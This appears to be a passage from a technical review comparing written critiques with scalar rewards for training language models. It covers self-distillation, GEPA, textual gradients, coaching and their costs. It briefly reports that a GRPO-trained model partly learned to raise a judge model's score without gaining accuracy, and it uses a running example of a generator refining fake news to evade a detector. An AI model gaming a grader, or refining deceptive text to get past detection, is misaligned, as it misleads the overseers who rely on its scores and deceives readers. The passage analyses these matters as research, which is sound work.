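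Guo, Liu and colleagues found a similar benefit for agents that use software in *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (October 2026). The feedback was what the environment returned after each action, such as the output of a tool. In a simulated customer-service job, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model completed 27.2% of tasks at least once in four tries before training. SDPO raised this to 30.4%, and GRPO, which used task rewards, raised it to 33.3%. When the model also learned to predict what the environment would return, its success rate rose to 38.7% without any reward. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the prediction method reached 43.2%, compared with 39.1% for GRPO and 36.8% for SDPO.

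The likely reason is that the untrained model couldn't make much use of the feedback. In a run without the prediction task, the teacher that saw the feedback succeeded 30.1% of the time and its student 29.4%, so there was almost nothing to distil. With the prediction task, the teacher reached 46.7% and the student 38.7%. But a better teacher didn't always produce a better student. A lower weight on prediction gave the best teacher, at 49.1%, but its student reached only 36.5%.

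Training a model only to predict feedback harms its performance. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, success fell from 27.2% to 20.1% when they switched off self-distillation and kept the prediction task. When Luo and colleagues trained a model only to write critiques of mathematics answers, using the brief critiques available to them, average accuracy fell from 27.0% to 9.1%. A model needs some signal about what to write, from a score or a teacher, and predicting feedback can only supplement that signal.

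### Scores for phrases and critiques as instructions

Text2Grad (2025) stays closer to ordinary reinforcement learning. It matches each phrase of a critique to the words in the output it refers to, and gives those words their own reward. Given the note on the ferry story, it would penalize "an inspector found a crack in the hull" and leave the rest of the sentence alone. This improves on a single score for the whole draft, but as Song and colleagues object, it turns the critique back into numbers. The advice to name an official whom a reader could look up matches no phrase in the draft, so it would be lost.

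Luo and colleagues went furthest in the other direction with their feedback-conditional policy, which has no reward in its training objective. It learns to write a response $o$ given both the prompt $x$ and the critique $c$ that the response received. By Bayes' rule, the ideal result is

$$\pi(o\mid x,c)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(o\mid x)\,p(c\mid x,o)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $p(c\mid x,o)$ is the chance that the response would get this critique. In training, the caught ferry story would follow the complaint about the inspector. In use, the developer puts praise in front of the prompt instead, such as "nothing in this story looks invented", and the model writes something likely to earn it. In a second stage, the model writes responses to praise, receives new critiques of them, and trains on these pairs.

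The model learned to respond to the critiques. On MATH500, it solved 68.5% of problems when the prompt began with praise and only 17.1% when it began with harsh criticism. After both stages, it averaged 38.7% on five mathematics tests, against 38.4% for GRPO and 27.0% for the untrained model. The two methods effectively tied, but GRPO was at a disadvantage because its rewards were scores from GPT-5-nano, the small model that also wrote the critiques, even though a program could have checked the answers to most mathematics problems exactly.

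At equal accuracy, GPT-5-nano scored GRPO's answers higher than those of the policy trained on critiques. This suggests that GRPO had partly learned to raise its score without becoming more accurate, and that the other policy had done so less. But critiques that praised answers with words like "concise" made training unstable, because the model wrote shorter answers, received more praise for brevity and shortened them further. Luo and colleagues had to remove remarks about length from the critiques.

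The researchers still used some scores. They used correctness to choose one right and one wrong answer to each problem for the first stage, and GPT-5-nano's scores to decide which critiques counted as praise.

### When a better teacher makes a worse student

Self-distillation seems safe as long as the teacher is better than the student. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, proved in June that this isn't enough. For a small, idealized update of size $\eta$, the SDPO loss changes the average reward by

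$$-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left(r(y),\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_T(y)}\right)$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher. The reward improves only if the student overuses bad answers, compared with the teacher, more than it overuses good ones.

Their counterexample has three possible answers, worth 1, 0.5 and 0. The figures below are invented to illustrate it. The last two columns give the student's probabilities after one small update ($\eta=0.1$), first with the SDPO loss and then with the loss Agrawal and colleagues propose.

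| Answer | Reward | Student | Teacher | After SDPO | After DistIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 5% | 50% | 7% | 9.5% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 65% | 5% | 57% | 59% |
| Bad | 0 | 30% | 45% | 36% | 31.5% |
| Average reward | | 0.375 | 0.525 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

The teacher gives the mediocre answer a much lower probability than the student does, so the SDPO update takes probability away from it. Most of that probability goes to the bad answer, because the student already gives it fairly often and rarely gives the excellent one. The average reward falls even though the teacher is clearly better than the student.

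The setback in this example is temporary. If the teacher stayed the same and the updates continued, the student would eventually match it and earn 0.525. In real training, however, the teacher changes with the student, and the model may see each prompt only a few times.

The second objection is that SDPO corrects each word given the words before it but ignores how that word affects what follows. If a story opens with a promise of inspection results, most of the suspicious details will come several sentences later. SDPO would correct those details without discouraging the opening that led to them. Agrawal and colleagues constructed a two-step problem in which this kind of training got stuck at an average reward of 1/3, while accounting for later consequences raised it to 2/5.

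Their method, DistIL, addresses both problems. It minimizes the cross-entropy between teacher and student over the student's own attempts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DistIL}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[-\sum_t\sum_v \pi_T(v\mid s_t)\log\pi_\theta(v\mid s_t)\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the prompt and the text so far. In the idealized case, each update moves every probability the same fraction of the way towards the teacher's, so the average reward must rise if the teacher's is higher. DistIL also makes a word less likely if it tends to lead to disagreement further on. This could have a side effect in creative writing. Cross-entropy is high wherever the teacher is unsure of the next word, so the method may discourage openings that leave many good ways to continue.

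On science questions, DistIL averaged 76.1% with Qwen3-8B after five hours of training, compared with 73.0% for SDPO and 71.1% for GRPO. On LiveCodeBench, it solved 48.2% of problems, compared with 46.7% for SDPO and 40.5% for GRPO. The 1.5-point lead over SDPO is two problems out of 131. In a separate test, removing the correction for later consequences made the results worse and less stable, which is better evidence than the benchmark scores that the second objection matters in practice.

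The researchers also trained on 738 mathematics problems chosen because a related 4-billion-parameter model had failed all 512 attempts at each. GRPO had no successes to learn from and left its models unchanged. DistIL, in which the teacher had access to the correct solutions, raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition from 50.3% to 55.3%, while SDPO left it at 49.6%.

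### Answers that leak from the feedback

In all these methods, the teacher has privileged information, which the student will never see. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, gave reference solutions to a teacher and found that the trained student began to cite a "reference solution" that wasn't in its prompt. These citations became more common over 100 training steps. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined.

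Their explanation starts from an identity. Let $R$ be the privileged information. When the loss measures how far the student is from the teacher, it splits into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}^*+I(Y_t;R\mid X,Y_{<t})$$

The first part, $\mathcal{L}^*$, measures how far the student is from the teacher's average behaviour over all the information the teacher might have seen. The second part, the mutual information, measures how much the next word $Y_t$ depends on $R$, and the student can't legitimately reduce it.

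Suppose half of the possible critiques lead the teacher to give "inspector" a probability of 0.03, and the other half lead it to give 0.57. The student doesn't see the critique, so its best prediction is the average, 0.30. Even at 0.30, the loss for that word stays at about 0.20, and each critique moves the student's probability up or down. These changes cancel on average, but Yang and colleagues argue that they don't cancel reliably in a real training run. The student can also lower the loss by memorizing which solution belongs to which prompt. The useful part of the signal dominates early in training, but once the student is close to the average, mostly the harmful part remains.

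They propose letting the reward decide whether a word becomes more or less likely, and letting the teacher decide only by how much. As *CEPO* (2026) sets out the method, the advantage of a word becomes

$$\hat A_t=A\left[(1-\lambda)+\lambda\,\mathrm{clip}(w_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\right],\qquad w_t=\left(\frac{\pi_T(y_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t)}\right)^{\mathrm{sign}(A)}$$

where $A$ is the GRPO advantage of the whole attempt. For a failed ferry draft with $A=-0.25$, the word "inspector" has $w_t=10$. With $\lambda=1$ and a limit of 20% either way, its advantage becomes −0.30, while a word that the teacher strongly prefers gets −0.20. The whole draft still becomes less likely, but the suspicious word is penalized most. On visual reasoning problems, this method did better after 200 steps than GRPO did after 400.

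Because of this protection, the method, like GRPO, learns nothing from a group in which every draft fails, however informative the critiques are.

The opposite failure is also possible, where a perfect teacher teaches the student nothing. *PAST* (2026) proves this with a student that writes a string of random zeros and ones and succeeds only if they are all the same. The teacher sees the last digit of the student's attempt and repeats it throughout, so it always succeeds. But the student writes that digit last, so it can't use it to choose the earlier ones. Averaged over many attempts, the teacher recommends zero and one equally often at every position, which is what the student already does, so distillation doesn't change the student. A reward for uniform strings could eventually teach the student to copy its first digit, though it would rarely succeed by chance at first.

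### Confidence without knowledge

Kim and colleagues found another way that a well-informed teacher can harm a student. A model that knows the answer expresses little uncertainty. On 100 mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model working on its own wrote about 13,000 tokens per problem, including 182 expressions of uncertainty such as "wait" or "maybe". When given a full solution, it wrote about 1,900 tokens and nine such expressions.

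They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers, written either unaided or with the solution in view. Training on unaided answers lowered its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition only from 54.8% to 51.0%, while training on answers written with the solution in view lowered it to 20.2%. In the second case, the model had learned to skip the doubts and checks that would have revealed its errors. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), a similar experiment lowered scores for all four models tested.

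SDPO caused the same kind of damage. With full solutions as feedback, it reduced accuracy on AIME 2024 by about 40%, while GRPO slightly improved it. The damage was smaller when Kim and colleagues removed the long reasoning from the solutions. They also ran GRPO with a penalty on ten words that express uncertainty, and accuracy fell, though by less. This is good evidence that suppressing doubt helps cause the decline.

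These results seem to contradict those of Hübotter and colleagues, whose SDPO models wrote much shorter answers and were more accurate. The variety of the problems may explain the difference. Hübotter and colleagues' chemistry questions came in only six main types, and their programming test reused its 131 problems. When Kim and colleagues trained on up to 128 mathematics problems, SDPO also learned those problems quickly. With 512, it fell behind GRPO. On new problems, it did worse than the untrained model even when the training set contained thousands.

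Reported results also depend on when accuracy is measured. Agrawal and colleagues report each method's best result on the mathematics tests within the first 100 steps, and SDPO did about as well as the untrained model or slightly better. If accuracy peaks early and then declines, as Yang and colleagues observed, reporting only the best result can leave out most of the decline. Under the conditions tested in *CEPO*, SDPO fell below the untrained model on four of five benchmarks.

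Most of these failures involved complete solutions, which reveal more than a typical critique. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, ranks information as riskier the more it presupposes the solution, with the final answer the riskiest. The agent experiments by Guo and colleagues fit this ranking, since adding correct outcomes and success labels to SDPO's feedback lowered the smaller model's success rate from 30.4% to 22.5%, below the untrained model's. But according to *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026), the same reference can help or harm depending on which attempts the student trains on.

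### Training against an opponent

None of these studies trained a model against an opponent that was learning at the same time. The feedback came from tests, software environments, fixed judge models or a simulated customer, none of which was adversarial.

A detector that retrains each round would probably cause more trouble for methods that don't test the revision. Suppose the critic blames the inspector, but the detector reacted to the length of the sentence. SDPO and DistIL would train the generator to avoid inspectors without checking whether that helps. The refinement method of Song and colleagues would send the revised story back to the detector. If one of the four original drafts had passed and the revision failed, the revision would have an advantage of −0.25 and become less likely. This test requires a second draft for every critique, and the training program would still need to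 check that the revised story is false.

Leakage could be a particular problem when the critic has access to other sources. In the study based on NBC News stories, critiques helped most when they contained facts from articles the generator couldn't look up. Those facts are useful in a prompt, where they apply to the story being written. If self-distillation trained them into the weights, the generator might learn to write as if it had read articles it hasn't seen. General advice, such as leaving the cause of a cancellation open, is more likely to help with other stories.

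## Whether critiques reduce the number of attempts and the cost

Researchers who train models on critiques often report needing far fewer attempts. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many, and in theory the reduction can be exponential. These are gains in sample efficiency, which usually counts only the attempts, or rollouts. Developers also pay for tokens, and a method that needs fewer rollouts can still require models to read and write much more text for each one. Calls to the critic are a separate expense, because the critic may be far larger than the model being trained. If people write the critiques, their time may cost more than the computing.

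A simple rule shows when critiques pay for themselves. Suppose a rollout and its score cost $r$, a critique costs $c$, and critiques on every rollout cut the number of rollouts by a factor of $k$. The total cost falls if

$$\frac{r+c}{k}<r,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{c}{r}<k-1$$

The caught ferry story has 15 words and its critique has 37. If cost depends only on the words written, $c/r$ is about 2.5, so critiques would have to cut the number of drafts by a factor of more than 3.5 to lower the total cost. For an agent that works half an hour on each attempt, a critique adds almost nothing to the cost, so even a small reduction in attempts is worthwhile.

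### GEPA

The best-known claim of a large saving comes from a prompt optimization method that Agrawal, Tan and colleagues introduced in *GEPA* (2025). GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) starts with a pool that contains one simple prompt and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a prompt from the pool and run it on three training tasks.
2. Record each attempt, its score and any text that the scoring produced, such as a compiler error or a list of unmet requirements.
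3. Have a language model read these records, work out what went wrong and rewrite the prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same three tasks. If the average score improves, test the prompt on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best validation average.

In step 1, GEPA considers every prompt that has the top score on at least one validation task, then drops any that another prompt beats on some tasks and at least matches on the rest. It picks at random from the remaining prompts, called the Pareto set, favouring those that lead on more tasks. A prompt with a mediocre average can therefore remain a candidate if it handles a few unusual cases well. On four tasks, this rule produced an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when GEPA always revised the prompt with the best average. Both versions learned from the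 same kind of critique, so about half of the gain depended on how GEPA used the scores.

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on six tasks, using Qwen3-8B. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts for each task.

| Task | Untrained (%) | GRPO (%) | GEPA (%) | GEPA's lead (points) | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 19.00 | 6,871 |
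| HoVer (finding the evidence for a claim) | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 13.66 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (using an outside model without leaking private data) | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 5.19 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 2.73 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 0.69 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | −6.00 | 1,839 |

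The paper's headline figure of "up to 35x fewer rollouts" comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. The search continued to 3,593 rollouts because nobody could know at 678 that it would find nothing better. Over whole runs, GEPA used between 3 and 13 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. IFBench is also an odd benchmark for measuring speed, because GRPO scored lower there than the untrained model.

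GEPA made few calls to its critic. With Qwen3-8B, it needed 17 to 90 rewrites per task, fewer than one for every 20 rollouts. Most of the rollouts only tested new prompts on the validation set. With the commercial model GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA's runs on all six tasks cost $86 in total, but there is no price for the GRPO runs to compare this with.

### Changing a prompt and changing weights

GEPA's two largest leads over GRPO, on HotpotQA and HoVer, are well above the sampling error of about four points for 300 test questions. On both tasks, however, GEPA's written feedback named the correct documents that the system had failed to find, while GRPO received only a number, so the leads reflect this extra information as much as the use of language.

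GRPO may also have had too little training. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues note that other projects use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. They report adding up gradients over 20 steps before each update. If these are the same steps counted in each 500-step run, the weights changed only 25 times. GRPO trained only a small add-on to the model in the main comparison, but the gap was similar when it trained all the weights on a version of HoVer.

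A prompt can tell a model which method to use, but unlike training the weights, it can't give the model a skill it lacks. This may be why GRPO did better on AIME. A long prompt also makes every call more expensive, because the model has to process it each time. GEPA turned a one-line instruction for HotpotQA into several hundred words.

GEPA doesn't necessarily find the best possible prompts, though. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use* (Sayana, Todi and Jash, 2026) used GRPO to train a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to write prompts for the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose weights stayed fixed. On Web of Lies, a set of puzzles about who is telling the truth, its prompts reached 90.1%, compared with 67.5% for GEPA's. On simulated customer service, they reached 91.3% for a shop (GEPA's reached 82.6%) and 83.3% for an airline (GEPA's reached 79.2%). In all three cases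 the small model learned from scores alone. The tests were small, with fewer than 50 questions for Web of Lies, but the gap on Web of Lies is too large to be chance.

Sayana and colleagues also ran their training with and without critiques on two other tasks. The critiques went into the small model's context along with earlier prompts and their scores. On a task about nested brackets, training levelled off after 102 steps with critiques and 195 without. On a task about ambiguous pronouns, it levelled off after 75 steps with critiques and 180 without. By the rule above, critiques saved money only if they raised the cost of each step by less than 90% on the first task and less than 140% on the second. The final scores were only 2.6 and 2.9 points higher with critiques, a difference of about one question in tests of this size, so it isn't clear that critiques improved the result.

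### When each attempt is expensive

Some attempts cost far more than a paragraph of text. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* describes Feedback Descent, a method for such cases that doesn't change any model weights. An evaluator comments on each candidate, and a language model acting as editor reads the best candidates and all the comments so far, then proposes a new candidate. The program keeps a few leading candidates and can run for up to 1,000 rounds.

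In the main example, the candidates are molecules that might bind to a target protein, written as strings of text. A docking simulator estimates how well each one fits the protein. One molecule earned a reward of 5.04 and another 4.24. The evaluator's fuller report showed that the first molecule bound more weakly and scored higher only because it was more drug-like. The report also attributed the weak binding to a missing chemical group, which the editor could then add.

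Feedback Descent needed 3.8 times fewer docking calculations on average than REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method for designing molecules, and it matched or beat other methods specialized for that task. On prompt optimization, it did about as well as GEPA and better than GRPO. The use of words instead of scores may not explain the whole reduction in docking calculations, because the evaluator's report also included chemical properties from other software and similar molecules from a database, and the editor had already learned some chemistry in training.

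Stanford AI Lab argues that detailed feedback takes little extra work because the evaluator has already done the reasoning and only has to write it down. That is fair for a human expert or a language model that judges by reasoning, but not for a small classifier such as RADAR's detector, which doesn't reason in words.

Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, trained the critic together with the policy, for agents that take many steps. Their critic predicts in words what will follow from an action. It might predict, for instance, that changing an order before checking the customer's identity will break the shop's rules. To learn such predictions, it doesn't need to see complete attempts. After an action leads to a new state $s_{t+1}$, the model predicts how things will go from there, and then merges that prediction with what just happened:

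$$d_t=B(r_t,\,s_{t+1},\,d_{t+1})$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for the step, $d_{t+1}$ is the prediction from the new state, and $B$ is an instruction to combine them into one summary. The critic learns to write $d_t$ before the action is taken. This is a verbal form of the Bellman backup, the standard way to learn long-term rewards from single steps. The model then turns its prediction into a critique, revises the action, and learns to choose the revised action on the first attempt.

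On simulated customer service tasks for a shop, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 42% of tasks, compared with 32% for GRPO and 31% for PPO, an older reinforcement learning method. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the lead over the better of those two methods shrank to four percentage points. On mathematics, where each attempt counts as a single action, the larger model did slightly worse with this method than with PPO.

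The method can reuse old attempts, which halved the number of new ones with little effect on the results. Hong and colleagues estimate that it reduces the number of attempts on customer service by a factor of up to nine, because many reinforcement learning systems discard groups in which too many attempts fail. However, each training step requires generating at least five extra pieces of text: two predictions, the merged summary, the critique and the revised action. The researchers gave all the methods the same number of weight updates, but not of tokens.

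A conventional critic that estimated only the reward still predicted the shop results better than the verbal critic did, accounting for 41% of the variation compared with 33%. But the verbal critic could also suggest a better action.

### Comments from people

People's time is often the scarcest resource. In *From Words To Rewards*, Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026) had 26 participants teach an agent to follow a hidden path across a grid with landmarks such as a chair and a clock. Some participants wrote comments on the agent's route. A language model converted each comment into labels of 0 or 1 for particular squares, and a reward model learned from those labels. Other participants saw two routes and picked the better one, which is the usual method in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

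After four comments, 25.5% of the agents followed the path exactly, compared with none after four choices between routes. A single comment helped more than a perfect marking of every square on the agent's route, because a comment can mention a place where the agent has never been. Similarly, the ferry critique suggests including an official whom a reader could look up, which no draft has yet done.

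These results came from people who had read two paragraphs of advice on how to comment. Without that advice, none of the agents learned the exact path, partly because participants mentioned things the language model had no access to, such as the hidden path. In another test, ten comments on videos of a simulated robot arm raised its reward by 40%, while ten comparisons helped much less.

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues measured effort mainly by counting interactions, but writing a comment takes longer than making a choice. If it takes three times as long, a fair test would compare four comments with twelve choices.

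### Judges and coaches

The cleanest comparison covers tasks without checkable answers, such as writing a chapter of a travel guide. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used one feedback model in two roles, with the same written criteria and the same number of rollouts. As a judge, the model gave each response a score from 1 to 10, which GRPO used as the reward. As a coach, it wrote general advice, such as replacing vague claims with details that a reader can picture. The policy then learned by self-distillation to write as it would if it could see the advice.

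The researchers trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, each with feedback from a copy of itself or from GPT-4o, and tested them on five benchmarks. Coaching won 18 of the 20 comparisons, tied one and lost one. On new prompts similar to those in training, its lead was only 0.3 to 1.4 points out of 100. Its lead was larger on some unfamiliar tests. For example, coaching raised one model's win rate against a reference model from 45.9% to 50.8%.

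Ye and colleagues report that both methods cost about the same, because generating responses and calling the feedback model took most of the time. When a language model has to read every response anyway, having it write a critique costs little more than having it give a score.

A smaller experiment suggests that developers could avoid most calls to the critic. A 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 64.8 before training, 67.7 after training on scores and 68.6 after coaching. It scored 68.1 when its teacher saw only the written criteria and no comment on the response. This version needs no critic during training, but it made the model worse on a separate test of following instructions. Advice was better than a score only when the coach could write freely. When the coach had to choose one of ten fixed pieces of advice, which carries no more information than a score from 1 to 10, the model scored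 66.3.

A coach may also need training, which adds to the cost. *Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning* (2026) trained a coach on mathematics problems with checkable answers. The trained coach gave more useful advice than an untrained one on harder mathematics, text games and instruction following, so a developer could spread the cost of training one coach over many tasks.

### Evolving the prompt during reinforcement learning

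*Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) improves a model's prompts and weights at the same time. In each step, the model attempts ten problems five times under each of three prompts. The method uses the scores to update the weights and rank the prompts. A fixed reference model then compares successes with failures under the best prompt and edits that prompt. These critiques require extra tokens but no extra attempts, because they use the same 150 attempts as the weight update.

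DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 45.1% on BeyondAIME, a set of hard mathematics problems, when prompt evolution was combined with reinforcement learning, compared with 38.8% for reinforcement learning alone. On questions that required a search engine, another model scored 48.6% with the combination, 44.2% with reinforcement learning alone and 34.0% with prompt evolution alone. Prompt evolution alone improved quickly and then levelled off, so a comparison that stops early will favour it.

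The combined method also beat a version of GRPO that used the same amount of computing, by 15% in relative terms on BeyondAIME and 4% on another mathematics competition. Most of these figures come from single runs, although the gain on BeyondAIME persisted when Zhang, Chen and Stadie repeated the experiment. The method draws lessons only from problems with at least one success and one failure, so its critiques don't help a weak generator when every attempt fails.

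### The case for more attempts

Someone who accepts that critiques save rollouts can still prefer scores. If a method learns slowly but keeps improving, the extra attempts may be worth the expense, especially for a model that will run millions of times. A fake news story takes seconds to generate, and a small detector can score it with very little compute, so $c/r$ is high and critiques must save many drafts to be worthwhile.

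They can also object that a critique from a stronger model is a form of distillation. In the puzzle experiments by Song and colleagues, for example, the model may have been learning what its much larger critic knew. If so, critiques should be compared with training on the larger model's own answers, which might be cheaper still. The objection doesn't apply to the coaching study, where on all five benchmarks Qwen3-8B learned more from the advice of a copy of itself than from that copy's scores.

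A fair comparison of critiques and scalar rewards would start from the same model, change the same part of it, give the critic and the judge the same information, and keep the total cost equal. Existing studies meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Comparison | What the methods change | Information behind the feedback | What was equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal, Tan and colleagues: GEPA and GRPO | Prompt or weights | On two tasks, critiques name the missing documents | Starting model and tasks |
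| Sayana and colleagues: with and without critiques | Weights of the prompt writer | An added critic explains errors using the right answers | Training method |
| Hong and colleagues: verbal critic and GRPO or PPO | Weights | The policy's own model writes the critiques | Weight updates |
| Ye and colleagues: coach and judge | Weights | Same model and criteria | Rollouts and feedback model |
| Zhang, Chen and Stadie: combined method and GRPO | Prompt and weights, or weights alone | The critic also sees the right answers | Computing |

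None of these comparisons involved a detector that was also learning. In an adversarial loop, the detector trains on the generator's drafts. RADAR's detector used 500 new fakes in each round. The generator has to write those whatever feedback it gets, so critiques can only reduce the number of drafts beyond those 500.

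## Whether the content of a critique causes the improvement

A generator that receives a critique usually also gets another attempt and a signal that its last one failed. Many systems then keep only the draft or prompt that scores best. A sceptic can argue that the extra attempt, the failure signal and the selection produce most of the gains, and that the content of the critique matters little.

Extra attempts alone can greatly raise the chance of success. If 20% of ferry stories get past the detector, the chance that at least one of ten does is 89%, even if the critiques have no effect. Any advice might also lead the generator to add detail or follow the format more closely. If the program keeps only the best-scoring version, even random rewrites will bring some improvement. RADAR's test removed the critiques without replacing them, so it doesn't show whether other text of the same length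 would have helped as much.

Better tests replace the critique with something else and keep the number of attempts and the selection rule the same.

| What the learner gets instead of the critique | What equally good results would suggest |
|---|---|
| Another attempt without feedback | The extra attempt caused the gain |
| A bare verdict, such as "incorrect" | Knowing about the failure was enough |
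| General advice from a critic that hasn't seen the draft | The details of the draft didn't matter |
| A critique of another draft, or one that relies on a wrong answer | The critique didn't have to be true |
| The same information as a number or category | The information mattered, but the words didn't |

### Retries and placebos

*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of extra attempts. Thirteen open-weight models had up to ten attempts at each problem. In one condition, the model saw only its own earlier attempts, and in another, a teacher model also commented on each failure. The table shows how much accuracy rose between the first attempt and the tenth, using the best teacher for each model.

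| Task | Gain without feedback (points) | Gain with the best teacher (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) | 20.7 | 36.9 |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | 17.8 | 35.1 |
| BBEH Linguini (working out unfamiliar language rules) | 7.6 | 17.6 |
| ARC-AGI1 (visual puzzles) | 11.6 | 23.1 |

Retrying without feedback produced 43% to 56% of the gain, so about half of the improvement came from retrying alone. The remaining gain is probably a slight overestimate of what feedback adds, because choosing the best of many teachers after seeing the results favours lucky ones. Gains also varied more between students than between teachers, so a good critique is of limited use to a model that can't act on it.

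In *Form, Not Content?*, İşcan (2026) tested whether information about the errors in a failed program helps small programming models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. One prompt included this information, and a placebo prompt kept the same form but removed everything relevant to the task. On 40 tasks that the models found hard, with four attempts per task, they solved 10 with the real information and 12 with the placebo. İşcan also trained small add-ons to the model. The model solved 8 tasks after training on real error information, the same number as without training, and 10 after training on errors matched to the wrong tasks.

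Forty tasks are too few to rule out a difference of ten percentage points in either direction, and İşcan did not test whether the conditions were equivalent. The models may also have been too small to use the information. SDPO, the self-distillation method, also did little for the smallest models.

*Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026) found a clearer effect of content. The study let a model revise its own output until it hardly changed, and then introduced feedback. On the study's scale, targeted feedback moved the output by 0.54, feedback that didn't match the output by 0.43, and generic feedback by 0.26. Only the targeted feedback noticeably improved quality, so a critique that doesn't match the draft can change it a great deal without making it noticeably better.

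### Textual gradients

Prompt optimization provides a sharper test, because some of its methods rest on a specific claim about how critiques work. TextGrad, a prominent system of this kind, updates a prompt in much the same way as SALF but takes the comparison with gradients further. Let $\hat y$ be a model's answer with the prompt $\theta$, and let $L$ be the loss. Advice on how to change the answer stands in for $\partial L/\partial\hat y$, and turning it into advice on how to change the prompt stands in for the chain rule:

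$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}=\frac{\partial\hat y}{\partial\theta}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\hat y}$$

Rewriting the prompt then replaces the numerical step $\theta'=\theta-\alpha\,\partial L/\partial\theta$. Nothing in the analogy corresponds to the step size $\alpha$, which controls how far each update moves $\theta$.

TextGrad often improves prompts. *STEVE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to optimize prompts for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, and TextGrad raised accuracy from 18% to 44% on a hard counting task and from 27.5% to 32.0% on data science programming. But in earlier tests with an older model, it made the prompt worse in 5 of 30 settings.

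If critiques worked like gradients, false ones would push the prompt in the wrong direction. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen et al., 2025) tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in every role. The datasets were GPQA Diamond (expert science questions), Web of Lies (puzzles about who is telling the truth) and Multistep Arithmetic (sums with invented operators). Each run used 30 training questions in batches of three. In some runs, the researchers gave the critic a wrong answer for every question, such as the next option in a multiple-choice list.

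They ran each setting 30 times without validation, so every new prompt replaced the old one. They also ran each setting five times with validation, where the program wrote three prompts per batch and kept the best one if it beat the old prompt on 50 other questions.

Wrong answers caused no significant loss of accuracy in any of the 12 comparisons. Leaving the answers out caused a significant loss on Web of Lies in the runs without validation, but not on the other datasets. Oddly, a missing answer did more harm than a wrong one. Perhaps even a wrong answer shows the critic what kind of answer the task requires.

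Melcer and colleagues think the critiques mostly produced general instructions, such as to reason step by step, keep within the length limit or avoid answering "unknown". These instructions don't depend on the right answer to any particular question. When Claude improved the prompt without seeing any questions, accuracy rose on the science and arithmetic datasets. But critiques did better on arithmetic and, without validation, on Web of Lies, so they contributed more than generic advice could.

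The analogy also failed over longer training. A model that trains by gradients on 30 questions will eventually memorize them, including any wrong answers. The optimized prompts did about as well on the training questions after 100 batches as after the first ten, and the model never learned the wrong answers from them.

The evidence that wrong answers do no harm is weaker than it looks. Melcer and colleagues calculated that each comparison without validation had a 79% chance of detecting a large loss (0.8 standard deviations between runs), but each comparison with validation had only a 12% chance. The comparisons with validation, which used five runs, therefore provide almost no evidence about harm, and the others could have missed a moderate loss.

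### A trained critic, and more prompts to choose from

In another version of the experiment, closer to adversarial training, a critic judged the generator's answers without seeing the correct ones, and the program optimized both prompts. The critic was optimized for accuracy, though, not for defeating the generator. Wrong answers again caused no significant loss, but the tests had the same limits on what they could detect.

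On Web of Lies, a critic that gave scores from 0 to 100 did worse than direct feedback when every new prompt replaced the old one, but validating new prompts brought a large and significant gain in accuracy. In a follow-up, Melcer and colleagues varied the number of new prompts per batch. Testing one and rejecting it if it was worse brought no significant gain, but choosing the best of five did. In this case, much of the benefit came from having more prompts to choose from, as the sceptic would expect.

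Anyone who doubts that a critique's content causes the improvement has more trouble explaining why it matters which attempts the critique is about. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o to optimize prompts for an older model, and compared critiques of failed attempts with critiques of successful ones.

| Critiques used | GSM8k (school mathematics, %) | StrategyQA (common sense, %) | Object Counting (%) |
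|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial prompt) | 76.3 | 88.7 | 77.9 |
| Of successful attempts only | 76.5 | 86.8 | 76.1 |
| Of failed attempts only | 84.1 | 91.5 | 92.2 |

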